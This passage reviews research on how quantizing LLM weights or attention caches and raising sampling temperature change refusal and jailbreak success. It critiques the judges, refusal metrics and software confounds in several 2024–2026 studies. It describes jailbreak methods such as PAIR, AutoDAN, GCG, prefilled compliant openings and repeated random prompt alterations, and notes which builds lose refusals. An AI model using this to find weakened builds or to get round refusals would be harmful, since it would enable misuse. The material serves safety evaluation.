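In the decoding attack Chen and colleagues used, random sampling alone made the original Llama-2 much easier to attack, and quantization usually made it easier still. People who deploy models often both quantize the model and raise the temperature to vary its replies. A test at a single temperature can't show whether one change worsens the effect of the other. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, therefore tested each precision at a range of temperatures. At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), and at 1.0 it picks each token with the probability it computed.

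### Nine models at three precisions and six temperatures

Prasad and Pal tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families, each at 16 bits, as an 8-bit GPTQ build and as a 4-bit AWQ build, at six temperatures from 0 to 1.0. They report results for 161 of the 162 combinations, with about 2,000 replies per combination and about 322,000 in total. Six judge models labelled the replies, which makes the results less dependent on any one judge's quirks but can't remove errors that all six share.

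Attack success at 4 bits stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The only clear increase was in SmolLM3-3B, a small Hugging Face model, from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal describe SmolLM3-3B as the weakest of the nine before quantization. They conclude that ordinary quantization usually has little effect on safety, and that 8-bit and 4-bit versions can be reasonable for strongly aligned models.

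The result for the seven models is good evidence against a general collapse of refusal at 4 bits. The evidence for the advice about strongly aligned models is much weaker. SmolLM3-3B, the one fragile model, had a weak baseline, which fits the idea that weak alignment makes a model fragile, but it may have suffered for some other reason, such as its size or a poor match with AWQ. Earlier results are mixed. In the Kharinaev study, Mistral, which had less safety training than Llama, lost more than Llama with some methods and less with others. Llama-2 refused almost everything at the start but still refused less often under Chen and colleagues' attack.

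The 8-bit builds also use a different method (GPTQ) from the 4-bit builds (AWQ), so the design can't show what GPTQ does at 4 bits. Other audits of these methods are less reassuring. According to Kaya, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that AWQ, GPTQ and 2- to 3-bit GGUF builds changed refusal by up to 57 points.

*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) disagrees with Prasad and Pal, concluding that compression after training "systematically degrades guardrails". It illustrates this with a single request that a 16-bit model refuses and its 4-bit NF4 build answers, which is weak evidence that guardrails degrade in general.

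### Sampling changes individual decisions more than averages

Prasad and Pal consider sampling the larger risk. Their decision flip rate measures how often the decision on a prompt changes when the model answers it again. It reached 53.0% for vulnerable models at temperature 1.0, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average, as with churn between builds.

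Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, found similar instability without quantization. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt 20 times per model, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts led to a refusal in some runs and compliance in others.

Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how many times the tester samples each prompt. If a model complies with a prompt with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent samples do not all agree is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, this is 18% for two samples, 41% for five and 65% for ten, even though the model is equally safe in all three cases. A flip rate is therefore useful for comparing a quantized build with its original only if both answered each prompt the same number of times.

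The effect of temperature on the average harmfulness score also varies between models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the Llama-based models always had a higher average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral-based models showed no discernible difference.

Sampling matters far more than some other sources of randomness, such as batching. Processing several requests together can change a reply slightly even at temperature 0. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports that this changed 0.51% of safety labels in a local test. On review, only 17 of the 63 candidate changes were genuine, which implies a corrected rate of 0.16%.

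### Why the effects of rounding and temperature overlap

If quantization and temperature amplified each other, a build could pass separate tests of each and still fail when a user combines them. The usual way to check for this in an experiment that varies two factors is to calculate their interaction:

*I* = *A*(4-bit, high) − *A*(4-bit, zero) − *A*(16-bit, high) + *A*(16-bit, zero)

Here *A* is the attack success rate at the given precision and temperature. If *I* is zero, the separate effects add up. If it is positive, the combination raises the attack success rate by more than their sum, and if it is negative, by less.

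Prasad and Pal's Compound Degradation Index has the same interpretation and ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. Most of the range is below zero, so the combination usually did less damage than the sum of the separate effects. If the index is on the scale of attack success, the worst case exceeded that sum by 4.5 percentage points. Even when the index is negative, the combination can be worse than either change alone. Suppose attack success is 20% for the original model at temperature 0, 30% after quantization alone and 28% at the higher temperature alone. Adding the two increases to the original rate gives 38%. An interaction of −0.05 would lower this to 33%, which is still above 30%.

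A simplified example shows how such an overlap can arise. Suppose a reply depends on one choice between refusing and complying, and the model scores refusal higher by a margin *m*. At temperature *T* it complies with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*m*/*T*)), and at temperature 0 it refuses whenever *m* is positive. Now suppose rounding lowers the margin by 1.5 on two prompts.

| Prompt and build | Margin | Compliance at temperature 0 | Compliance at temperature 1 |
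|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline, original | 1.0 | 0% | 27% |
| Borderline, quantized | −0.5 | 100% | 62% |
| Firm refusal, original | 4.0 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Firm refusal, quantized | 2.5 | 0% | 7.6% |

On the borderline prompt, quantization alone adds 100 points and temperature alone adds 27, but together they add only 62. Either change can tip the decision, so their effects overlap. The interaction has the opposite sign on the firm refusal, where quantization alone has no visible effect, temperature alone adds 1.8 points, and the two together add 7.6. The average for a test set depends on its mix of prompts, so a low index for one set doesn't guarantee a low index for another.

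Evidence suggests that rounding mostly changes borderline decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) examined two models that answer questions by choosing an option. The original version of one of them, Clef-flash, gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. All the decisions that changed in the Q8_0 build, and 90% of those that changed in the Q4_K_M build, were on those questions. A build in NVFP4, another 4-bit format, changed only 11 of the 18,125 decisions in which the original was at least 90% confident. These were not refusal decisions, but Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam (2026) in which 4-bit rounding likewise broke the refusals that the original held most weakly.

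A test at temperature 0 records no change for the firm refusal in the table, because both builds refuse. But if a user samples 25 replies at temperature 1, the chance of at least one compliant reply is 36% with the original and 86% with the quantized build. Prasad and Pal recommend that anyone making claims about safety at higher temperatures report both average attack success and how stable the decisions are over several samples.

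### The jailbreak studies of 2024

At the start of 2024, few studies had tested jailbreaks on quantized models. The survey *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) noted that 8-bit quantization did not seem to harm safety much but might make some jailbreaks easier.

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, studied models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and MosaicML families. An early version, *Increased LLM Vulnerabilities from Fine-tuning and Quantization*, compared models such as Llama 2, Mistral and MPT-7B with fine-tuned versions such as CodeLlama and SQLCoder, according to HackerNoon's reprint. It claimed that the results "conclusively show" that models are vulnerable after both fine-tuning and quantization. The September 2024 revision still reports that fine-tuning generally raises jailbreak success, but says that quantization has "variable effects".

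The revised conclusion fits later work much better. Fine-tuning was also the larger cause of harm in many of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* helps explain why. Its experiments separated the effect of new training content from that of the mechanics of fine-tuning, including quantization, by also training models on their own answers. This training eventually reduced safety slightly, but far less than training on new content did.

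In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) tested Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, with seven types of attack. Their 56 questions cover seven topics at eight levels of harm. They attacked an AWQ build directly, then gave the AWQ and GPTQ builds the prompts they had developed on the original model. The table shows attack success according to human labels.

| Attack type | Original | AWQ, direct | AWQ, transferred | GPTQ, transferred |
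|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 33.9% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| Misleading context | 30.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Role play | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 62.5% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
| Automated search (AutoDAN) | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| Automated search (GCG) | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% | 48.2% |

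PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG look for prompts that work on a particular model, so their prompts are likely to work less well on any changed version of it. Belkhiter and colleagues instead interpret the last two columns as greater robustness in quantized models. Someone who downloads a quantized model can also attack it directly. When Belkhiter and colleagues attacked the quantized models directly, the drop for PAIR shrank from 28.5 points to 8.9, and the drop for AutoDAN from 28.6 points to 7.1. With 56 questions, these smaller drops amount to five and four questions, and the rise for plain requests amounts to six, so all three could easily be chance.

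GCG's drop of 15 questions is the only one in the direct test that is clearly too large to be chance. When GCG prompts were transferred from the original model to the AWQ build, the result depended on the labels. Human labels showed GCG's success falling from 92.9% to 42.9%, while a GPT judge found that full compliance rose from 41.1% to 62.5%. This is weak support for the claim that quantization protects a model from complex attacks, especially as Vicuna already answered a third of the plain requests before quantization.

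Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, studied a simpler attack, in which a user randomly alters a prompt and tries again. They tested 17 models on the 450 prompts of SORRY-Bench, with 25 altered copies of each. They counted an attack as successful if the share of harmful replies exceeded a threshold, which they set using human labels on 1,220 replies to balance the judge's false positives and false negatives. Without such a threshold, an attack would count as successful even if the judge wrongly labelled just one of the 25 replies as harmful.

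Models with 8-bit weights and activations stayed about as safe as the originals. Those with 4-bit weights tended to be less safe. Llama 3's safety fell by 10.5%, presumably in percentage points, because the study subtracts success rates to compare them. The main tests used greedy decoding, so the randomness came from the altered prompts. Vega and colleagues also found that altered prompts sometimes raised jailbreak success further when they varied the temperature.

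Later work partly confirms these results. Prasad and Pal also found little harm at 8 bits, but the 8-bit SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B, which also had 8-bit weights and activations, broke down completely in the tests by Al Hakim and colleagues. At 4 bits, Prasad and Pal's result for seven of nine models is evidence against a general loss. The two studies do not contradict each other, because repeated attempts can reveal a weakened refusal that hardly affects average attack success. Comparing them directly would require running both tests on the same builds.

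### Two-bit builds and the chat format

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It learns to refuse mainly at the beginning of its own turn. If someone else writes a compliant opening there, the model has to detect the harm and switch to a refusal mid-reply, which is harder than refusing at the start.

Park and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Quantization Breaks the Format* (EMNLP industry track). They started the assistant's turn with compliant openings in GGUF builds. According to Kaya's summary, they found that the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

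A likely reason is that small models have less spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. Agnihotri and colleagues saw a similar difference at 4 bits, where plain quantization raised compliance far more in Qwen3-1.7B than in Qwen3-4B. A badly damaged model may still continue a text but no longer keep to the turn order or chat format. It would then follow the opening it received, whether or not the request was harmful. One could test this explanation by giving the same builds harmless openings that don't fit the request and checking whether they follow those too.

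Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143*, a self-published set of tests on models of up to 14.8 billion parameters, also describes sharp rises in jailbreak success in Q2_K builds of small models. It adds little independent support because its judges agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.104).

At least at 4 bits, a model's size alone doesn't determine whether quantization makes it more or less resistant to jailbreaks. SmolLM3-3B became easier to attack in Prasad and Pal's study, while Llama-3.2-3B complied less often with jailbreak prompts in Kaya's.

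### A failed attack may be a broken reply

Attack success falls when a model refuses more, but also when it can no longer write a useful answer. To comply with a complex jailbreak, a model must first understand a long or disguised request, so a model damaged by quantization may resist these attacks without becoming any better at recognising harm. This could partly explain the lower attack success in *HarmLevelBench*.

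The SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B is an extreme case of how much safety results can depend on the scoring method. Two automatic classifiers scored it at 100% attack success. With a judge that separated invalid replies from unsafe ones, its share of unsafe replies fell from 6.9% to 0%, because 99.8% of the replies were invalid.

Counting refusals, harmful answers and broken replies separately solves this problem, but it doesn't show whether a rise in refusals is an improvement. The builds in Prasad and Pal's study that became harder to attack may recognise harmful requests better, or they may have begun to refuse harmless ones too. Telling these apart requires testing the builds on harmless prompts, preferably ones written like jailbreaks.

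## Audits that set refusal losses against general quality

When a quantized model refuses less, quantization may have damaged its safety behaviour in particular or its abilities in general. Three audits from 2026 measured refusal and general quality on the same builds, which is necessary to tell these apart. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar reported builds that did ordinary tasks as well as before, but whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by up to 68 percentage points. A change of software may explain much of that loss. Agnihotri and colleagues found their largest safety loss in a model that had also lost most of its ability to write code. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou reported the clearest case of refusals failing while general quality held up, but they quantized the attention cache and left the weights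 at 16 bits.

### Good answers and fewer refusals

Many people check a quantized build with general quality scores and test its safety later, if at all, so Kadadekar asked whether a good score justifies skipping the safety test. The audit covers 51 builds of six models: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral-7B. Forty are GGUF files at seven levels, from 16 bits down to Q2_K, five are 4-bit AWQ builds, and six are 4-bit GPTQ builds. Each model's baseline is its 16-bit GGUF file, except for the two 7B models, which use Q8_0.

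Each build answered 735 prompts that tested general quality, including summarization, question answering, coding and creative writing. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which scores a reply by how closely a language model's internal representations of its words match those of a reference answer. Another 220 prompts tested refusal, with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts.

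A build is "hidden-danger" if its quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. A "near-hidden-danger" build can lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine builds met the first definition and one met the second.

| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, by phrase list | Refusal, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | −44.3 |
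| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | −21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 | not published |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 | not published |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | −3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K (near) | −2.12 | −11.36 | −8.4 |

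The last column comes from the judged rates in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer, unreviewed report from Kadadekar's own research project. With 220 prompts, the margin of error on a difference between two builds is up to about 9 points if the samples are treated as independent. The drops of 11 to 14 points are close to that margin, and the largest drops are far beyond it.

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds fall in the hidden-danger category. The other four also refused less. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 24.5 points of refusal with AWQ and 47.7 with GPTQ, while Qwen2.5-7B lost about 14 and 19 points respectively. Qwen2.5-1.5B also lost 13 to 14 points of BERTScore, so an ordinary quality check would have caught the problem.

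| Format | Builds compared with a baseline | Hidden-danger | Refusal shifts, by phrase list | Largest judged change, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | −1.8 to +0.9 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | −4.5 to +5.0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | −1.8 to +3.2 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | −10.0 to +1.4 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | −13.6 to +18.6 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus 1 near | −56.8 to +16.4 | 16.36 |
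| AWQ | 5 | 3 | −61.8 to −14 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | −68.2 to −12.3 | 51.36 |

The GGUF builds are much steadier down to Q4_K_M, where the judged refusal rate never moved by more than 2.73 points. In the technical report's judged rates, the largest changes at Q4_K_M and Q3_K_S both came from Phi-2 refusing more. For Q2_K, the report gives a maximum change of 9.09 points, again from Phi-2 refusing more, but the paper gives 16.36. The report also shows no judged refusal rate falling by more than 44.3 points in the smaller models, so the maxima for AWQ and GPTQ presumably come from the 7B models.

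Kadadekar concludes that Q5_K_M is the lowest level that needs only a model-by-model review, and that AWQ and GPTQ should always get a direct safety test. Banterhearts goes further and advises against AWQ and GPTQ in any safety-critical use. The advice to test is sensible and easy to follow, but whether to reject the two methods depends on whether their rounding caused the refusal losses.

### A phrase list and a judge disagree

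The hidden-danger label depends on a script that searches for about 15 refusal phrases. The script misses many refusals even when quantization is mild. For Mistral-7B at Q8_0, it counted refusals on 23.6% of the harmful prompts, while the judge counted 91.3%. The two Mistral builds made with AWQ and GPTQ received the label based on this measure alone.

Quantization can also change the wording of a refusal. Llama-3.2-1B's refusals most often began with "I can't assist with" in the original and "I can't provide instructions" in the AWQ build. The AWQ build's refusal rate was 31.8% by the phrase list and 62.6% by the judge. The drop from the original is still large by the judge, but much smaller than by the phrase list.

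If the label were based on the judge's refusal rates, the three GGUF builds in the first table would lose it, because their judged losses were 3.6, 3.7 and 8.4 points, while the five AWQ and GPTQ builds with published judged rates would keep it. The evidence that general quality scores can miss a refusal loss therefore comes almost entirely from AWQ and GPTQ builds.

Neither measure is reliable at Q2_K. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate falls from 93.6% to 36.8% by the phrase list, but the judge puts it at 97.7%. Banterhearts suggests that models at Q2_K may have refused in unusual words, or that the judge may have mistaken garbled text for refusals. No human labelled the replies. The measures also disagree on Llama-3.2-3B, whose refusal rate rose from 76.4% to 95.0% at Q3_K_S by the phrase list, while the judge scored it at 100% at every GGUF level. The audit did not include harmless prompts,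 which would show whether the Q3_K_S build refuses everything.

For the two Llama models, the GGUF labels seem to come from an earlier judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, whereas Gemma 3 12B labelled the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Banterhearts acknowledges that the two judges may apply different standards, so some of the fall from 100% in the judged rates could come from the change of judge. That change can't explain all the losses across models, since Gemma labelled both sides of the comparison for Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and their rates still fell by between 16.4 and 29.5 points.

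### The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different software

A fair comparison would change only the stored weights, but the AWQ and GPTQ builds also ran in different software from their baselines. They ran in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, while the baselines and all the GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. Kadadekar (2026), in *Self-Quantized Phi-2 (GPTQ 4-bit) for Quality-Safety Correlation Research*, adds that AWQ and GPTQ each needed their own software image because their dependencies conflicted. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds refused less than their baselines, while refusal rose in some of the 34 GGUF builds and fell in others.

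Software can most obviously affect refusal through the chat format. Ollama normally adds the markers that separate turns, but in Transformers the programmer has to add them. Without them, a chat model may treat a request as text to continue and never reach the point in a chat where it learned to refuse. Banterhearts states that every format received identical prompts and the same prompt templates, but this does not establish that the Transformers script added the markers.

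The Phi-2 results give some reason to suspect that it didn't. The original model's refusals most often began with "I'm sorry, but as", while the most common opening in the GPTQ build was "answer 1 research and identify", which reads like the continuation of a worksheet. The Q2_K build, with far fewer bits per weight, still scored 55.0% on the phrase list, compared with 3.2% for GPTQ, so damage from quantization seems a less likely cause, though it is possible in principle.

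Kadadekar's project had already studied software as a possible cause. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) compared safety behaviour across the serving programs Ollama, vLLM and TGI, and Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) lists "backend-driven template divergence" among the effects it covers. A simple, direct control would be to run the 16-bit originals through the same Transformers script and measure their refusals. Kadadekar loaded those originals in Transformers to probe their internal activations, but the paper gives no refusal rates for them there.

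Results from other groups also make a general collapse under AWQ or GPTQ unlikely. Kharinaev and colleagues, Al Hakim and colleagues, and Prasad and Pal found little or no loss of safety on English requests in most of their AWQ and GPTQ builds. Many of these models are larger than the ones Kadadekar found most fragile, so size could explain part of the gap. But when Agnihotri and colleagues quantized the small Qwen3-1.7B with AWQ, its compliance with unsafe requests rose by only 3.6 points, compared with a judged loss of 16.4 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model of about the same size.

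### Why quality would rise as refusals collapse

Rounding a model's weights raised BERTScore by 8 points, which is a strange result. ROUGE-L rose even more in Llama-3.2-1B, by 25.8 points with AWQ and 27.3 with GPTQ. This metric scores the longest sequence of words that a reply shares with the reference answer in the same order.

Banterhearts attributes the quality gain to the lost refusals, arguing that a model that complies with harmful requests writes long, fluent answers, which score better than short refusals. But the quality scores come from separate, harmless tasks such as summarising and classifying, so losing refusals could not have raised them this much unless the original model refused many of those tasks too.

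A change in how the models were run would better explain these scores. BERTScore and ROUGE-L both reward closeness to a reference text, so a model that drops its chatty introduction or stops at a different point can gain many points without becoming more capable. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) lists separate quality runs for the AWQ and GPTQ builds, so these scores did not all come from the same run.

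AWQ and GPTQ choose their stored values in quite different ways, yet they shifted BERTScore by nearly the same amount in each of the four models that have scores for both methods.

| Model | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.27 | +8.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −13.67 | −12.98 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.46 | −0.26 |

AWQ and GPTQ never differ by more than 1.2 points on the same model, while the shifts range over 22 points between models. This suggests that a model's AWQ and GPTQ builds shift for the same reason. The software is a likelier cause than 4-bit storage, because the Q3_K_S build of Llama-3.2-1B has fewer bits and gained only 0.98 points.

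Rounding may still have contributed to the refusal losses. By the phrase list, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 23 points less often with GPTQ than with AWQ, although both builds ran in Transformers. A software change that both builds shared can't easily explain a gap that large, unless their separate images behaved differently. The audit is therefore good evidence that a downloaded AWQ or GPTQ model, run in a particular way, can refuse far less than its users expect, but weak evidence about how much of that is due to quantization.

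### What a second judge can settle

To check the labels, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies that Gemma had already judged. The two models' labels matched on 89.9% of replies overall, 98.0% on the bias questions, 91.1% on AdvBench, 86.1% on jailbreak prompts and 73.8% on TruthfulQA. Kappa was 0.806 for AdvBench and 0.766 for jailbreaks. Where the refusal labels differed, Sonnet's were usually stricter. It labelled as compliant 371 replies that Gemma had labelled as partial refusals, typically harmful content with a disclaimer.

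The two judges' agreement makes it unlikely that the judged losses are a quirk of Gemma. But both judges saw the same replies, so their agreement can't show whether a missing chat format or a different program changed those replies. Human labels of those replies would have the same limitation.

Kadadekar also reports that none of the ten flagged builds changed class under Sonnet's labels. This finding is unclear, because the class depends on the phrase list, and three of the ten fall below the 10-point threshold on the published judged rates.

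### Why the correlations change sign

Kadadekar's more general argument uses correlations. If quality is a good proxy for safety, builds with better quality scores should also refuse more, and this should be true of every model. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure and calculated the correlation within each model. All 36 pairings were positive for some models and negative for others. For BERTScore and refusal by the phrase list, Banterhearts gives these values:

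| Model | Correlation | Builds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.935 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.574 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.275 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.461 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.613 | 5 |
| Phi-2 | −0.694 | 7 |

Each correlation is calculated from five to eight builds, most of which barely differ from the baseline, so one or two extreme builds determine its sign. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AWQ and GPTQ builds lost both quality and refusals, which gives a strong positive correlation. In Phi-2, refusal barely changed in any GGUF build, and the GPTQ build, with higher BERTScore and hardly any recognised refusals, lowers the correlation. The pooled correlation is equally sensitive to which builds are included. It is +0.122 over all builds, −0.195 without the Q2_K builds and +0.489 without Llama-3.2-1B.

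Chance would also produce split signs. If each of six models were equally likely to have a positive or negative correlation, all six would agree in sign only 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32 of the time, so we would expect about 35 of the 36 pairings to split even if the correlations were pure noise. The 36 pairings aren't independent, because they include both raw scores and changes from the baseline, and subtracting a constant baseline from a model's scores doesn't alter its correlations.

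The count of 36 rules out a strong link between quality and safety that is the same in all six models, but it can't show whether the link reverses between models or whether five to eight builds are too few to measure it. Kadadekar concedes that the individual correlations have little statistical power and treats the hidden-danger builds as the decisive evidence, so the argument again depends on the comparison with mismatched software.

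### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Kadadekar noticed that builds with large refusal losses also refuse in more varied words and at greater length. The Refusal Template Stability Index turns this into a score, using four features of a build's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the share of openings that occur only once
- how evenly the openings are spread (their entropy)
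- the average length of a refusal

For each feature, the index takes the size of the change from the baseline, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and weights it by how strongly that feature correlated with refusal loss in the study. A build that scores below 0.10 counts as low-risk. This threshold classed 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk and flagged all ten hidden-danger and near-hidden-danger builds for a full safety test. The share of one-off openings alone flagged nine of the ten.

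Kadadekar fitted and tested the index's weights on the same 45 builds. When the weights were refitted 45 times, leaving out one build each time, the index again caught all ten. But the choice of features and the cut-off stayed fixed, and other builds of the same model remained in the fitting data. Kadadekar looked for outside data but found no public set of refusals from quantized versions of one model on the same prompts. The paper therefore calls the index a study-internal screen that needs recalibration elsewhere.

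The index may also partly detect the change of software. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds scored above the cut-off, and a different chat format would change how replies begin. In any case, the index has limited practical benefit because it requires a build's replies to harmful requests, and a judge can label those replies with little extra effort.

### Two Qwen3 models at 4 bits

Agnihotri and colleagues compared safety with general ability in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. They tested each model at 16 bits (BF16), at 8 bits (INT8), with AWQ, and with a simpler 4-bit method they call INT4. The INT4 version of Qwen3-4B that they describe in detail uses round-to-nearest on groups of 128 weights. They coined the term "jagged robustness" for the idea that quantization damages some abilities and safeguards much more than others.

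The Qwen3-4B test used 300 prompts from each of four sets of open-ended requests. DeceptionBench measures how often the model goes along with a request to deceive, and SORRY-Bench measures how often it fulfils an unsafe request. InFoBench tests how well it follows explicit instructions, and WildChat contains ordinary requests from real users. The 95% margins of error below are calculated as if the two builds had answered separate samples of prompts.

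| Test | 16 bits | INT4 | Shift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive compliance | 42.67% | 53.67% | +11.00 | ±7.9 |
| Unsafe compliance | 14.67% | 19.00% | +4.33 | ±6.0 |
| Instructions followed | 83.33% | 82.33% | −1.00 | ±6.0 |
| Ordinary requests fulfilled | 66.00% | 57.67% | −8.33 | ±7.7 |

The rise in deceptive compliance is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is the largest of 12 shifts in the experiment, which compared three quantized builds on four tests. It would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for 12 comparisons. The rise in unsafe compliance could easily be due to chance.

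A separate run on 426 SORRY-Bench prompts, scored by a different judge, gives firmer evidence on unsafe requests. Compliance rose from 35.92% at 16-bit to 44.13% after quantization, an increase of 8.2 points with a margin of error of about 6.6 points. A simple check for refusal phrases found almost the same increase. The 16-bit rate was more than twice that of the first run, which shows that the absolute rate depends heavily on the judge and the set-up.

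Refusals in Qwen3-4B probably weakened at INT4, but it is less clear whether they weakened more than the model's general ability. Success on ordinary requests fell by 8.33 points, about as much as deceptive compliance rose. Scores on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge, fell by 4.39 and 5.00 points.

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that DeceptionBench scores moved more than SORRY-Bench scores because DeceptionBench's requests are subtler and sometimes morally grey. But the two shifts differ by 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the difference could be due to chance. The team also gave the model five worked examples before each open-ended prompt because this made its replies more coherent. People rarely use a chat model that way, and the examples could affect how it refuses.

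In Qwen3-1.7B, where 42% of the INT4 build's replies were repetitive, both the safety loss and the general damage were much larger.

| Test (Qwen3-1.7B) | 16 bits | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, compliance | 56.67% | +3.55 | +20.89 |
| HumanEval, programming | 41.46% | −3.05 | −32.31 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder knowledge questions | 42.56% | −3.73 | −19.32 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 13.20% | −2.40 | −7.60 |

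The INT4 build solved 9% of the programming problems, down from 41%. Anyone who ran a common coding or knowledge test would have rejected it without measuring safety, so the rise in compliance isn't specific to safety. With AWQ, all four shifts were small.

The quality test has to require written answers, though. The same INT4 build lost only 5.1 points on GPQA and 4.3 on ETHICS, because both tests are multiple-choice, and scoring a fixed set of options doesn't reveal the repetitive loops. A tester who relied on those tests alone might have approved the build.

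### Rounding the attention cache

Xu and colleagues kept their models' weights at 16 bits and rounded only the attention cache, which stores vectors called keys and values.

A result about cache quantization can't be assumed to apply to a GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ file. Cache quantization leaves the model's weights unchanged but distorts its stored record of the conversation, so the errors vary with the prompt, unlike the fixed errors in rounded weights. Methods that protect important weights do not apply to the cache. The same model file can also run with a full-precision or compressed cache, depending on the server's settings.

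The study covers eleven instruction-tuned models from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts in five sets. Not all of these are harmful requests. They include 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 450 from XSTest, many of them harmless. The main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance once the cache is rounded:

flip rate = (prompts that the original refuses and the rounded version answers) / (prompts that the original refuses)

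The measure counts changes in one direction only, so random changes alone would make it positive. Such changes seem rare here, at least for Qwen2.5-7B, where a simulated 8-bit cache flipped only 0.2% of refusals. An automatic classifier, WildGuard, labelled the replies and agreed well with human labels in a blind check (kappa 0.86).

| Model | Cache | Refusals that flipped | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
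| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% | 1.03 times the original |
| Llama-3.1 | 3 bits | 1.7% | rose to 31.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 bits | 0.8% | stable |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% | collapsed |

Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its AdvBench refusals while its perplexity rose only 3%, so a perplexity check would have missed the loss. Llama-3.1's perplexity got much worse, but it kept nearly all of its refusals. A single general decline can't explain both results, because the model with the larger rise in perplexity kept more of its refusals. Gemma-2-9B failed on both measures at 2 bits. Qwen2.5-7B did so already at 6 bits, where its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold, so a routine perplexity check would have caught the failure.

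Perplexity is a lenient test of general ability, however, because it averages over every token of ordinary text, and most tokens are easy to predict. In Kurt's tests of quantized weights, one model lost over nine points on school mathematics while its score on picking plausible sentences hardly changed. A hard reasoning task might have revealed a loss in Mistral-7B too. The Mistral-7B result shows that perplexity can't replace a refusal test, but it doesn't show that refusal was the only thing damaged.

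Xu and colleagues found no bit width that was safe for every model. Problems began at 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B, at 4 in Mistral-7B and only at 2 in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-9B. More parameters helped in one family, where Mistral-Small-24B was safe at 4 bits, but Qwen2.5-72B still lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. Very coarse rounding also left Yi-1.5-9B unable to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, it refused 85.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

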